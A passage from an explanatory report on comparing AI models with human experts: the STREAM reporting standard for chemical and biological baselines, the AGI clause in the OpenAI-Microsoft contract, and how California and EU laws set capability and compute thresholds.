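Developers still use human baselines in chemical and biological tests, partly because these tests are much cheaper than laboratory trials. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It gives either minimum or full credit for each part of a developer's report on a human baseline:

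| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including each expert's field | How the developer recruited them |
| Results | A suitable summary of human scores | The uncertainty, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

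The developer's own report has to include the details even if another organization ran the human test. This stops a company from citing an "expert score" and leaving readers to find out who the experts were.

The rule about differences is especially relevant to the VCT, where virologists answered only questions in their specialties while models answered questions from every specialty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* discloses this, and also that its own results exclude questions with images.

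Acceptable reasons for leaving out a human baseline include cost, legal restrictions and an uninformative result. For example, developers needn't test more experts if weaker models have already beaten experts by a wide margin. Developers who omit a baseline still have to offer another reference point, such as scores that a panel of specialists agrees in advance would be worrying or, for a less advanced model, the score of a leading one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with each other can hide a dangerous level of ability if all of them keep improving.

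A badly run human test can lower the experts' scores, which makes AI look more dangerous than it is. Someone using the result to trigger safety measures may accept this error more readily than one that makes AI look safer than it is, but it could still lead to needless restrictions.

STREAM covers only how developers report a test. A developer could meet every requirement and still choose a test that has little to do with making a weapon.

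### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a contract worth billions of dollars also depended on a comparison between AI and people. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts that OpenAI insisted on a clause ending Microsoft's rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to keep any single company from owning AGI, but the contract never clearly defined the term.

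In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial trigger. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI had a system capable of generating a set amount of profit, reportedly around $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor substitute. A narrow system might qualify by discovering a few very successful drugs, and competition might keep prices too low for a system that matched people at everything to qualify.

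OpenAI's board also had a conflict of interest, since declaring AGI would have freed the company from its obligations to Microsoft. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. That dealt with the conflict of interest, but the term "AGI" was vague and the panel still had to decide what it meant. A panel judging Astra could have reached opposite conclusions depending on whether it compared Astra with typical adults, experts or an idealized human.

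In April 2026, the companies replaced these triggers with dates, so the panel never had to decide. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and revenue sharing until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft would have required the company to settle on one answer about whether it had reached AGI. In September, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and said the term no longer had anything to do with that agreement and was now more of a mission or a "spiritual" idea. Around the same time, Altman said OpenAI wasn't quite there, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it was 80% of the way.

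Fixed dates make sense in a business agreement because both sides know what they have agreed to, but they wouldn't work for safety, since a model's abilities don't develop on a fixed schedule.

### Do AI laws compare models with people?

Current AI laws rely mainly on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this framework depends on specific legal thresholds for computing power.

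The California law, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a human comparison. The definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model could contribute to such an incident by, for example, providing "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

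The law doesn't specify which expert sets the standard. A model that answers half the VCT questions correctly scores far above the average virologist, so its advice could count as expert-level even though it is often wrong. But if the standard is what a leading specialist could help someone achieve in a laboratory, the same score is weak evidence that the model meets it.

The California definition also covers some acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, when an AI commits them without meaningful human oversight. This part of the definition compares conduct rather than ability, so nobody has to decide how skilled the person would be.

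The European Union's AI Act compares models with each other. It places extra duties on general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The ability threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model could fall below it and still be better than any human expert at something dangerous.

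A safety threshold based on computing power stays the same when newer models appear, is easy to check, and doesn't depend on a human score. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed limit will miss a growing number of dangerous models unless lawmakers lower it or add tests of what the models can do.
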